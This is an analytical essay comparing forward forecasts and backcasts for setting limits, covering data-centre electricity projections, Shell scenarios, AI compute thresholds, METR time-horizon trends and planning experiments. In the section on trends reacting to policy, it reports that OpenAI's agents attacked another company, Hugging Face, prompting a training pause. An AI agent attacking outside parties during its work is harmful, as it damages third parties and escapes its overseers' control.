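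The IEA builds its projection from physical equipment, relying mainly on the computer industry's own forecast of server shipments. It then converts servers into electricity use. In a simplified example, servers that draw one gigawatt (GW) on average use 8.76 TWh in a year. Servers account for around 60 percent of a modern data centre's consumption, and cooling, storage and other equipment for the rest, so the whole site uses about 14.6 TWh.

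The four cases differ in how quickly people take up AI, how fast hardware and software become more efficient, and how much shortages of equipment and grid connections delay construction. The IEA puts the Base Case at around 1,200 TWh in 2035. The 45 percent in the table is the IEA's own figure, and the two reductions are calculated from the rounded totals.

| Case | What differs from the Base Case | Electricity in 2035 | Compared with Base |
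|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster uptake of AI, sturdier supply chains, more flexible siting and operation | Over 1,700 TWh | About 45% more |
| Base | – | About 1,200 TWh | – |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for services, faster gains in efficiency | About 970 TWh | About 19% less |
| Headwinds | Slower uptake, local bottlenecks, tight supply chains | About 700 TWh | About 42% less |

The range is 700 to 1,700 TWh, or about 80 to 194 GW of average load. The 1,000 TWh gap is more than twice what all data centres used in 2024.

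The two lower cases show why the drivers matter as well as the totals. In the High Efficiency Case, people use as much AI as in the Base Case, but each task takes less electricity. In the Headwinds Case, AI spreads more slowly and companies build less data-centre capacity. If demand fell below the Base Case, a grid planner would want to know why, because a delayed data centre may still be built.

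The IEA accurately calls the three variants "sensitivity cases", because they come from one model with different inputs. By Börjeson and colleagues' distinction, they are closer to a forecast with a wide margin than to a set of exploratory scenarios.

The IEA's projection for 2030 has barely moved, from 945 TWh in the original Base Case to 950 TWh in its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption grew by 17 percent in 2025, to 485 TWh, as the agency had projected. But two large changes had offset each other in the 2030 projection, as happened when the carbon budget stayed at 130 Gt. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the agency expected that spending to rise by 75 percent in 2026, which would suggest a higher figure. At the same time, shortages had worsened, especially of the fast memory that AI chips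 need, which the IEA expected to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. If consumption kept growing at 17 percent a year, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, so the projection of 950 TWh depends on these shortages slowing growth.

Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's later *World Energy Outlook 2026* has data centres using 1,000 TWh in 2030, 50 TWh more than the Base Case. The new figure comes from a different scenario, the Stated Policies Scenario, so the agency has not necessarily changed its view.

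A planner could reasonably take the central case for 2030, since one year of data supports it and the IEA thinks that bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term paths less likely. The central case is much harder to defend for 2035, because the agency says that new chip factories and power equipment, together with heavier uses of AI, could justify an even higher case after 2030. A planner who in 2025 took 1,700 TWh as the worst case for 2035 may have to raise it.

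Planners who instead took their worst case from developers' own plans would probably build far too much. Asianet Newsable also reports that demand from planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Texas and Northern Virginia far exceeds the peak demand that the local grids can support, and the IEA does not expect companies to build them all.

### Shell's mixed sets

Shell still publishes scenarios, and its recent sets include both scenarios built forward and a backcast. *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025), which deals with energy and AI, has three scenarios. In Surge, AI brings a new wave of economic growth. In Archipelagos, worries about borders, trade and resources hold technology back. In Horizon, the backcast, the world reaches net zero by 2050 and limits warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century.

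In the cautionary note that accompanies the set, Shell calls Surge and Archipelagos "exploratory", meaning that it assumes no particular outcome and uses plausible assumptions to work out what could happen. It calls Horizon "normative", meaning that it assumes society pursues the 1.5°C limit and then works out how this may occur, using what Shell believes is technically possible but "not necessarily plausible". Horizon is therefore a backcast, like its predecessor, Sky 2050, which also worked back from 1.5°C.

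Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) keeps the same division, and its revisions affect the two kinds of scenario differently. Because economic troubles, conflicts and geopolitical tension are likely to continue, the team rewrote Archipelagos with slower growth and less support for new low-carbon technologies. This raised the scenario's warming in 2100 from 2.2°C to 2.5°C. Horizon still ends at 1.5°C because the team starts from that figure, so worse conditions change the path instead, requiring steeper cuts or more carbon removal.

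Comparing the two scenarios is useful because a planner can see in Archipelagos where present tensions might lead and in Horizon how much would have to change to keep warming a full degree lower. But reading the set as a likely range of 1.5 to 2.5°C would be a mistake, and averaging the two figures would be a worse one, because the lower figure is an assumption.

Sometimes planners don't have to choose between scenarios. In all three of the 2026 scenarios, liquefied natural gas grows along similar paths to about 550 million tonnes a year by the end of the decade, and demand diverges only later. Presumably many of the plants that will supply it are already under construction, which would make this growth a predetermined element in Wack's sense. Someone planning a gas terminal for 2030 can use the 550 million tonne figure without deciding which scenario to believe. Someone planning for 2045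 faces the same choice between scenarios as the town did with its reservoir.

### Criticisms and replies

Many critics object that two axes leave out most of the uncertainty. If ten forces can each turn out in two ways, there are 1,024 possible futures. Fixing two of the forces leaves 256 in each quadrant, and the quadrant's storyline describes only one of them. In practice, teams may also disagree about what the axes are for. In *Practising the scenario-axes technique* (2006), Susan van 't Klooster and Marjolein van Asselt report that some members of a Dutch scenario team they observed treated the axes as the foundation of the scenarios, while others treated them as scaffolding to remove once the stories were written.

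Defenders reply that most of the 1,024 combinations are incoherent or make no difference to the decision, and that the storyline covers the forces left off the axes. Planners can also do without axes by using the inductive method van der Heijden describes, in which a group collects possible events, links them into chains of cause and effect, and only then looks for the structure. These responses are reasonable if the purpose is to make managers think, but much less convincing when somebody wants a number, because the highest and lowest figures depend on which forces the writers happened to combine.

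The IEA's cases have this problem even though they aren't built on axes. None combines slow uptake of AI with fast gains in efficiency. If the High Efficiency saving applied in full to the Headwinds Case, data centres would use about 570 TWh in 2035, well below the bottom of the published range. The true saving might be smaller, because the Headwinds Case already includes some gains in efficiency. Greater efficiency may also encourage more use of AI. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten each year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

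A second complaint is that the choice of forces reflects the views of the people who make it. A key message of Shell's 2025 scenarios is that the world needs continued investment in oil and gas in every one of them. About $600 billion a year now goes into exploration and production, and Shell says the world will require this for decades. The figure holds in every scenario, but an oil company wrote them all. Shell's reason is that output from existing fields declines two to three times as fast as demand might, and that may be correct. But a group that expected demand to fall faster would have written a different third scenario, and the $600 billion might not have held in it.

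Wack responded by bringing in outsiders whose thinking differed from the company's, and planners since then have often invited critics to their workshops. Publishing the assumptions also helps. Shell releases the data behind its scenarios, so others can change an assumption and see the effect. Neither remedy is complete. The IEA doesn't sell servers itself, but its main input comes from the industry that sells them, which has an interest in expecting growth. The best check is to compare past projections with what happened, though that record is still short. Growth in 2025 was in line with the agency's projection.

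Readers also tend to treat the middle scenario as a forecast. Schwartz warned against writing exactly three scenarios for this reason, but Shell publishes three. Shell (2026) calls Horizon a "normative middle case" because its economic growth lies between that of Archipelagos and Surge. Readers who treat the middle scenario as a forecast would therefore choose Horizon, the only one of the three whose assumptions Shell does not claim are plausible.

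The usual advice is to write two or four scenarios and give them names that do not suggest a ranking, so that readers do not take one as a forecast. But the IEA calls its Base Case the central projection, so readers who take it as a forecast are reading it correctly. Shell says that its scenarios are not intended as predictions, yet on the same page it lists as a key message that emissions from the energy system are "likely" to peak within a decade. Agreement among all three scenarios is weak evidence that an outcome is likely, because the same team wrote them.

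The most important objection to using scenarios to set thresholds and budgets is that a set of scenarios without probabilities contains no rule for choosing. Schwartz left probabilities out on purpose, because managers who see them tend to plan for the most probable scenario and ignore the others. That is a good reason if the aim is to widen what managers consider, and experiments can test whether it improves their judgement. Another reply is that under deep uncertainty, where experts honestly disagree, a single probability would only conceal their disagreement.

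Both replies explain why scenario writers should not supply the probabilities, but someone still has to set the number. That person can look for a figure that is tolerable in every scenario. If there is none, she has to favour some futures over others, whether or not she calls this a probability. For example, a grid planner who builds for 1,200 TWh in 2035 is assuming either that demand of 1,700 TWh is unlikely or that the shortfall would be bearable. A regulator can test her assumption only if she says which one she is making. The regulator could test the first by tracking server shipments and the second by asking what would happen if the grid fell short on a cold evening.

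## What happens to each number when the trend changes?

A grid planner who builds for 1,200 TWh and a government that caps emissions rely on forecasts of different things. A compute threshold for AI shows the difference most clearly, because a regulator could set one by either method. The model below is illustrative and does not come from the literature.

### One threshold, set forward and backward

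Suppose a regulator wants a reporting rule to cover every AI model whose developer used at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest model. Her law takes effect in two years and has to state a fixed number, so she forecasts the frontier, meaning the training compute of the largest model at that time. If the frontier is *C*₀ today and grows by a factor of *g* each year, it will be *C*₀*g*ᵗ after *t* years. A threshold that lies a factor of *w* below it is

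forward threshold = *C*₀*g*ᵗ/*w*

With *C*₀ at 10²⁶ FLOP, *g* at 4, *w* at 10 and *t* at 2 years, her threshold is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the frontier instead grows by a factor of *g*′ a year, the right threshold is *C*₀*g*′ᵗ/*w*, and hers is off by a factor of (*g*′/*g*)ᵗ. If the frontier grows fivefold a year instead of fourfold, her threshold is too low by a factor of about 1.6. If it only doubles each year, her threshold is four times too high, and if it stops growing, no existing model reaches her threshold.

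Her colleague works back from a harm. He believes that a model with an effective compute of *E*∗ could help a small group disable a power grid, and he wants every developer who reaches that level to report. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year, the training compute needed to get there falls by the same factor, so he needs

backcast threshold = *E*∗/*a*ᵗ

With *E*∗ at 10²⁶ and *a* at 3, his threshold two years from now is 10²⁶/9, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency instead grows by a factor of *a*′ per year, his threshold after *t* years is wrong by a factor of (*a*′/*a*)ᵗ. If *a*′ were 6, the two-year threshold would be four times too high.

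Her threshold depends on the growth of compute and his on the growth of efficiency, so a change in either trend affects only one of them. If compute grows faster than she expected, her threshold is too low, and some smaller developers have to file reports that nobody wanted from them. His threshold is too high if efficiency grows faster than he expected, and dangerous models then go unreported.

Her threshold can also be exactly right for her purpose but wrong for his. At the rates above, a model just below her threshold in two years will have 144 (16 × 9) times the effective compute of a model a tenth the size of today's largest. The threshold still works if the rule is meant to cover the few leading companies (a relative threshold would do the same without a forecast), but it fails if the rule is meant to catch a particular danger.

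### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The rate of 3 in the backcast is a published estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, that interval alone would lower a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to anywhere from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

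Later estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed many tests on a single scale and found rates above the earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the gain at several times a year, and possibly ten times or more. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated a range of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

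The table shows what each rate does in two years to a backcast threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | A middle value, within Epoch AI's "several times" | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 times | Low end of the range from MIRI | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | High end of the same range | 2.8 × 10²² |

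The highest and lowest thresholds differ by a factor of 400, partly because the estimates behind them count different things. The threefold estimate covers pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. The MIRI range also includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to reason and follow instructions. The range measures "catch-up" progress, or how much less compute a developer needs to match a level someone else has already reached. The colleague needs this rate for his threshold because he wants to know when followers can do what the leader did. But the rate may be inflated, because developers may have tuned later models to the tests and many of these models use more computation when they answer.

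*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that agree, each implying threefold to fourfold gains per year. They are the estimate by Ho and colleagues, one based on the falling price of using AI models, and a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic. Because these figures are of such different kinds, their agreement only weakly supports any of them.

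A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe the trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 72 percent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older type of network to the Transformer, the design most language models now use. The gain also depends on the size of the training run. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total improvement could be as little as twentyfold, less than the improvement in hardware. A backcaster who assumes a smooth threefold gain will therefore set the threshold too low in years without a major design change and much too high after the next one. Epoch AI's review adds that most of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, the rate could depend on how much good data developers can still find or make.

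### METR's doubling times

Forward thresholds have the same problem if the trend they extend is unclear. The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

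In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend using 228 tasks instead of 170. The two-year growth in this table is calculated from the doubling times.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth in two years | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 197 days | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 21 times | 131 days | 48 times |
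| Since 2024 | 109 days | About 100 times | 89 days | About 300 times |

Suppose a regulator wanted to require safety tests for any model whose horizon is at least a tenth of the longest expected two years later. The longest in the January table was 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With the new tasks, three trends from the same organisation and the same month would put the threshold at a task of 7 hours (the trend since 2019), 26 hours (since 2023) or about 160 hours, which is four working weeks (since 2024).

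The trend depends on the choice of tasks as well as the choice of years. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, a model from 2023, by 35 and 57 percent, and raised the estimate for the more recent GPT-5 by 55 percent. This made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend.

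In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success, and an extra term in the calculation had made the curves too shallow. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less, according to METR's post on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). On a trend that doubles every 89 days, a 20 percent cut equals about a month of progress, which is small compared with the choice between 13 times and 300 times.

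The doubling time is a more robust estimate than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Small errors in the doubling time still matter for a forward threshold, because they compound. A doubling time 10 percent longer or shorter than 89 days changes the two-year growth from about 300 times to about 180 or 570.

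### A changed rate

Besides the three failures in Lovins's article (a rate changes, a relation stops holding, or a measure stops being useful), a trend can fail because people react to the policy based on it.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. They found that since October 2025, the scores of the company's models on an index that combines many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to the help that AI systems gave the company's researchers.

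In the model's terms, *a* had risen but *g* had not. For a rough calculation of the effect, suppose the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that compute had been growing by a factor of 4 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, so that effective compute grew by a factor of 12. Growth 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale means a factor of 12 to the power of 1.9, or about 112, a year. If compute still supplies a factor of 4, efficiency has to supply a factor of about 28. A backcast threshold that assumed 3 would be almost 90 times too high after two years, while the forward threshold would still be a tenth of the way up to the frontier, as the regulator intended.

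The index may not follow effective compute so closely, and outsiders cannot check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That defence is reasonable, but it means that only the companies can estimate the most important term in a government backcaster's formula.

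The acceleration may not extend to every capability either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A threshold meant to prevent cyberattacks may therefore need a higher *a* than one meant to prevent political manipulation.

If only the compute trend changed, for instance because developers ran short of money or electricity, the forward threshold would fail but the backcast one would still work. Driving-force scenarios help with a change in either trend only if one scenario includes the new rate and the planner takes her number from that scenario.

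### A broken relation

Some of the trouble comes from using compute as the measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower values mean better predictions. He also wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

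A perplexity limit has a clear advantage for a backcaster because it accounts for efficiency gains that a FLOP threshold misses, such as a developer reaching the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who made a similar point, calling perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

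But perplexity describes a model after pretraining, and post-training can make the same model far more capable. Ivanov measured this in open-weight models, which anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). On this estimate, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap made post-training one of the few ways left to improve.

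Backcasting from a dangerous capability is harder, because a backcaster cannot find *E*∗ by extending the curve. OpenAI's models could hold a fluent conversation at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and reason usefully step by step at about 0.91. Abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that OpenAI calls transformative appeared below 0.8. Pachocki says that nobody could have told from the scale in advance where these abilities would appear. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be. A backcaster therefore has to wait until a model shows the dangerous capability or leave a wide margin for error.

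When the relation between the controlled quantity and the outcome stops holding, a backcast threshold is no longer a meaningful limit, although the outcome it was meant to prevent is as undesirable as before. A forward compute threshold still identifies the models with the most training compute, but they may no longer be the most capable. Driving-force scenarios work best in this case, provided that one of them described post-training replacing pretraining as the main source of progress.

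### A worn-out measure

METR's trend shows how a measure can become less reliable while people still depend on it. METR's tasks take humans from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes more than 30. METR timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and estimated the rest. As models came to complete most of the tasks, the few remaining hard ones affected the result more. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours on the full set, but only a little over 7 hours when METR left out the publicly available tasks.

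Better results can even lower the estimated horizon. METR found that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimate would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the curve would have dropped more steeply and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. By May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

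How hard it is for a model to double its time horizon also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI models. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a planner who extends the trend line treats the two as equal because both are tenfold gains.

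METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, under a title that calls AI research capabilities ["harder to measure"](#). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

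Results from everyday work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. Opus 4.6 had already reached 50 percent on METR's 12-hour tasks in February. The two figures come from different models and different kinds of work, so they can be compared only roughly. Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark trend badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. But OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, so the real-world evidence gives more reason to doubt the level of the trend than its direction.

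If a capability measure no longer works, a forward threshold in FLOP is little affected, since developers can still count operations, but a forward threshold stated as a time horizon becomes unusable. The failure also weakens the backcast, because planners need a working measure of capability to locate *E*∗ and estimate *a*.

### A trend that reacts to the policy

Developers may respond to a regulator's threshold by training a model just below it, or by putting more effort into methods that the rule does not count. Ivanov doubts the perplexity cap on these grounds, because a cap on pretraining would give developers a stronger reason to improve post-training.

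Developers can also interrupt a trend themselves. In 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, according to an August report by Axios. Even a complete two-week halt would lower a path of fourfold yearly growth by only about 5 percent. Calls for restraint are even weaker evidence that the trend has changed. In September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down, METR was at Anthropic measuring the acceleration.

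Such reactions can make a forward threshold wrong. If the regulator's law slows the growth of compute, her forecast of the frontier was too high, and so is the threshold she based on it. To get it right, she would have to forecast the effect of her own law. Backcasting is better suited to reactions because the planner wants people to leave the existing path. But a limit on compute also gives developers a reason to need less of it, which can raise *a*. The colleague's threshold may then become too high because developers obey it.

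### Is backcasting independent of trends?

Lovins recommended working backwards to avoid extrapolation, but parts of a backcast still depend on trends. The outcome it starts from hardly does. A model that could disable a power grid is just as dangerous if developers buy chips faster than expected. Grid operators may improve their defences, though, so a capability that was dangerous in 2026 may be less so in 2030.

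The claim fails once the planner turns the outcome into a number for a later date. Leaving the number unchanged also relies on a forecast. A regulator who writes 10²⁶ FLOP into law and never revises it has assumed that *a* is 1, which is lower than any rate in the table above.

Climate planners come closer to independence because warming per tonne of CO₂ depends on physics. It does not fall each year as engineers find better methods, so their *a* is close to 1, although the carbon budget still changes when scientists revise estimates of past warming or projections for methane. An AI regulator has no such constant. She could avoid using *a* by testing each model directly for the dangerous capability, but she would need tests that remain valid over time.

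She can also shorten *t*. If she assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year but it actually grows sixtyfold, her threshold is 400 times too high after two years, 20 times after one, and about 4.5 times after six months.

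## What evidence is there that either method improves decisions?

A regulator who shortens *t* limits the damage from a bad guess, but she would also like to know whether working backward or forward helps people guess better. In most of the experiments, psychologists told people to plan an ordinary task, such as preparing for an exam or writing an essay, from the end or from the beginning. Research on scenarios consists mainly of case studies. For public targets, the best evidence is a handful of plans and forecasts old enough to compare with what happened.

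### Predicting when a project will be finished

People often underestimate how long their tasks will take, even when they know that similar ones took longer. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, tested whether planning in reverse order corrects it. In four experiments, they randomly assigned people to plan backward from the deadline, forward from the present, or without instructions about direction. The table shows how long before the deadline each group then expected to finish, on average.

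| Participants | Task | Backward | Forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 232 students | Getting ready for an imagined date at 8 p.m. | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 136 students | An imagined 12-page essay, due in two weeks | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| 147 students | A real project of their own, due within a month | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| 187 people recruited online | A real project of their own, due within two weeks | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

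In all four experiments, the backward planners expected to finish closest to the deadline. The pooled effect was about 0.39 standard deviations, so a typical backward planner predicted a later finish than roughly 65 percent of the other participants. The paper lists almost identical effect sizes for the first and fourth experiments on every measure, probably because of a copying error. This matters little here, because the averages in the table imply an effect of about 0.35 in the fourth experiment.

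A later prediction is better only if people do finish later, and only the fourth experiment checked whether they did. Two weeks after making their plans, 161 of the 187 people replied to a follow-up, and 125 of them had finished. Forward planners finished 1.93 days later than they had predicted, and people given no instruction finished 1.21 days later. The error for backward planners was 0.18 days, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

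Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning made predictions more realistic without changing when people finished, since finishing times did not differ reliably. But the averages are also consistent with backward planning reducing error partly by making people finish sooner. Backward planners finished 2.64 days before the deadline, compared with 1.98 days for forward planners and 1.79 for people given no instruction. Their prediction error was 1.75 days smaller than the forward planners' error, and finishing sooner accounts for 0.66 days of that difference. Compared with people given no instruction, their error was 1.03 days smaller, and finishing sooner accounts for 0.85 days. With only 125 people, the study cannot establish whether backward planning made people more realistic, quicker or both. The comparison also excludes the 36 people who replied but had not finished, who may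 well have been the most overoptimistic.

Even when the predictions were accurate on average, they were a poor guide to when individual projects would finish. Across all three groups, people who expected to finish a day earlier than others finished only about 0.3 days earlier.

Planning direction also had no consistent effect on how many hours of work people expected to need. In the fourth experiment they were already right on average, predicting 17.4 hours and spending 17.3. Planning backward therefore helped only with dates, not with hours of work, which are the closest thing to a budget in these experiments.

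The effect on dates may arise because people who start planning at the deadline stay close to it when they make a prediction, as people tend to stay close to any number they have just been thinking about. If so, backward planning would help people who are too optimistic but mislead those who are too cautious. Wiese and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because backward planners also reported more new insights in three of the experiments and expected more obstacles in two.

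Backward planners also expected to start later, and this difference was reliable in two of the experiments. Starting later is harmless for an essay that still gets finished on time, but a country that delays its emission cuts uses up its carbon budget while it waits. A backcasting team should therefore check whether its first milestones are late for a good reason or only because it planned backward.

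### Motivation and performance

Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017), in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, asked whether planning direction changes how hard people work. They ran five studies with about 300 university students, according to KQED's *How reverse planning for goals can help students succeed in school*. In one, American undergraduates arranged 15 activities, such as reading a chapter or reviewing their notes, into a plan for an upcoming exam. Those who planned in reverse order said they would put in more effort. KQED reports 44 students in this study, but Iasevoli (2018), in *Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests*, reports 53. In another study Iasevoli describes, 60 students at a Chinese business school prepared for an imagined interview at their dream company, with the same result.

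The studies that measured behaviour are more informative, because it is easy for people to say they will work hard. *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning* (Ünlü, 2024) summarises these studies. In one, students who planned a week of study backward completed more of the planned work than those who planned forward. In another, backward planners did better on a real exam, although both groups had hoped for similar grades. One of the researchers confirms in Quartz's *The order in which you plan makes a difference* that this was the students' final exam.

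The last study compared a simple goal, preparing for a midterm, with a complex one, preparing for a final. For the final, backward planners found the steps clearer, felt more confident and less time pressure, and were slightly more motivated than forward planners. For the midterm, planning direction did not affect motivation, and backward planners felt more time pressure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* likewise reports no difference between backward and forward planning for goals that are short-term or take only a couple of steps.

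This pattern is encouraging for backcasting because public targets are complex. But the five studies had 300 students in total, or about 30 per group, and studies with groups that small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overestimate its size.

For a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Ünlü tested the result again with a complex task, in which 104 people put 19 activities in order for a company event either one or six months away. Backward planners rated the task harder than forward planners did (4.82 against 3.39 out of 7). Overall, the groups did not differ in motivation, confidence or time pressure. When the event was a month away, backward planners were less confident of success than forward planners. When it was six months away, they were slightly more confident and felt less time pressure.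 Ünlü presents this as a benefit in the abstract, but neither difference was statistically reliable.

With about 50 people planning in each direction, the thesis's result is compatible with a true difference in motivation of up to roughly 0.4 standard deviations either way, so it does not refute Park and colleagues. It is evidence against an effect as large as 0.9 standard deviations, the size Ünlü designed the experiment to detect.

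Boulton (2019), in *Started from the future now we're here*, tested a method closer to backcasting as planners practise it. Students described the person they would ideally become, in the near or the distant future, and then planned how to get there, working either forward from the present or backward from that future. Across three studies, Boulton found some evidence that backward planning affected motivation when the vision was near, but none when it was distant. Because the results were inconsistent, Boulton advised companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises.

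### When backward prediction saves effort

*Why people predict backward or forward*, which summarises a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by the same authors, offers a reason why direction might matter. It begins with a paper maze that has one exit and many dead ends. Someone who traces a route from the entrance will keep running into the dead ends, while someone who starts from the exit will avoid them.

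Their model generalises this. Suppose there are two possible starting points and six possible outcomes. A planner looking forward from a starting point may have to consider six outcomes, but looking back from an outcome she has to consider only two starting points. Backward prediction therefore takes less work than forward prediction when outcomes outnumber starting points, and more when starting points outnumber outcomes.

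Six studies tested the model. Participants watched emojis follow one another on a screen until they had learned which ones tended to lead to which. They then had to choose the actions most likely to bring up an emoji that carried a large reward. The researchers designed these choices so that people who predicted backward would choose differently from people who predicted forward. Participants predicted backward when there were more outcomes than starting points and forward when there were more starting points than outcomes, even when they needed two actions to reach the reward.

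A government choosing a cap has a few options today and a vast number of possible futures, so on this model working backward should save it effort. But it can also give the wrong answer, because backward prediction in this model is biased by how often people start from each point. Suppose 90 cities try to cut traffic by building a tram line and 30 succeed, while 10 cities try a road charge and 8 succeed. Anyone who works back from the 38 successes will find that most of them built a tram, even though the road charge worked in 80 percent of the cities that tried it and the tram in only a third.

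Backcasters run this risk whenever they look at places that have reached the goal and copy what most of them did. They can avoid it by counting the places that tried the same thing and failed.

*Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems* explains that a forward search may waste time on actions irrelevant to the goal, while a backward search may waste it on states that cannot be reached from the starting point. Carbon removal raises the second problem in climate backcasts. Unreachable states are harder to spot in policy than in a laboratory, where participants have many trials to learn what leads to what.

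### From personal projects to public targets

Students planning an essay control nearly every step, have written essays before, and find out within weeks whether the plan worked. A government with a target for 2050 depends on firms, voters and other countries to meet it, and most of its members will have left office before anyone knows the result.

Wiese and colleagues suggest that backward planning may help most with distant projects, because people tend to picture the distant future in simplified terms. The effect seemed slightly stronger for projects with longer deadlines in their third experiment, but there was no reliable sign of this in the fourth. All the deadlines in both experiments were within a month. Ünlü's and Boulton's studies used longer horizons and found no reliable benefit, so there is little reason to expect one over 25 years.

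I think the bigger gap is that nobody in these experiments had to work out the number that matters most in a backcast. The exam date was fixed, and the goal was to pass. Participants didn't have to decide how much warming is acceptable, or find a response function that turns it into a limit on emissions. The experiments test something like the milestone step. For that step, the evidence justifies trying reverse order, since it takes little effort and may make a timetable less optimistic, but it doesn't make a cap of 65 MtC more likely to be right.

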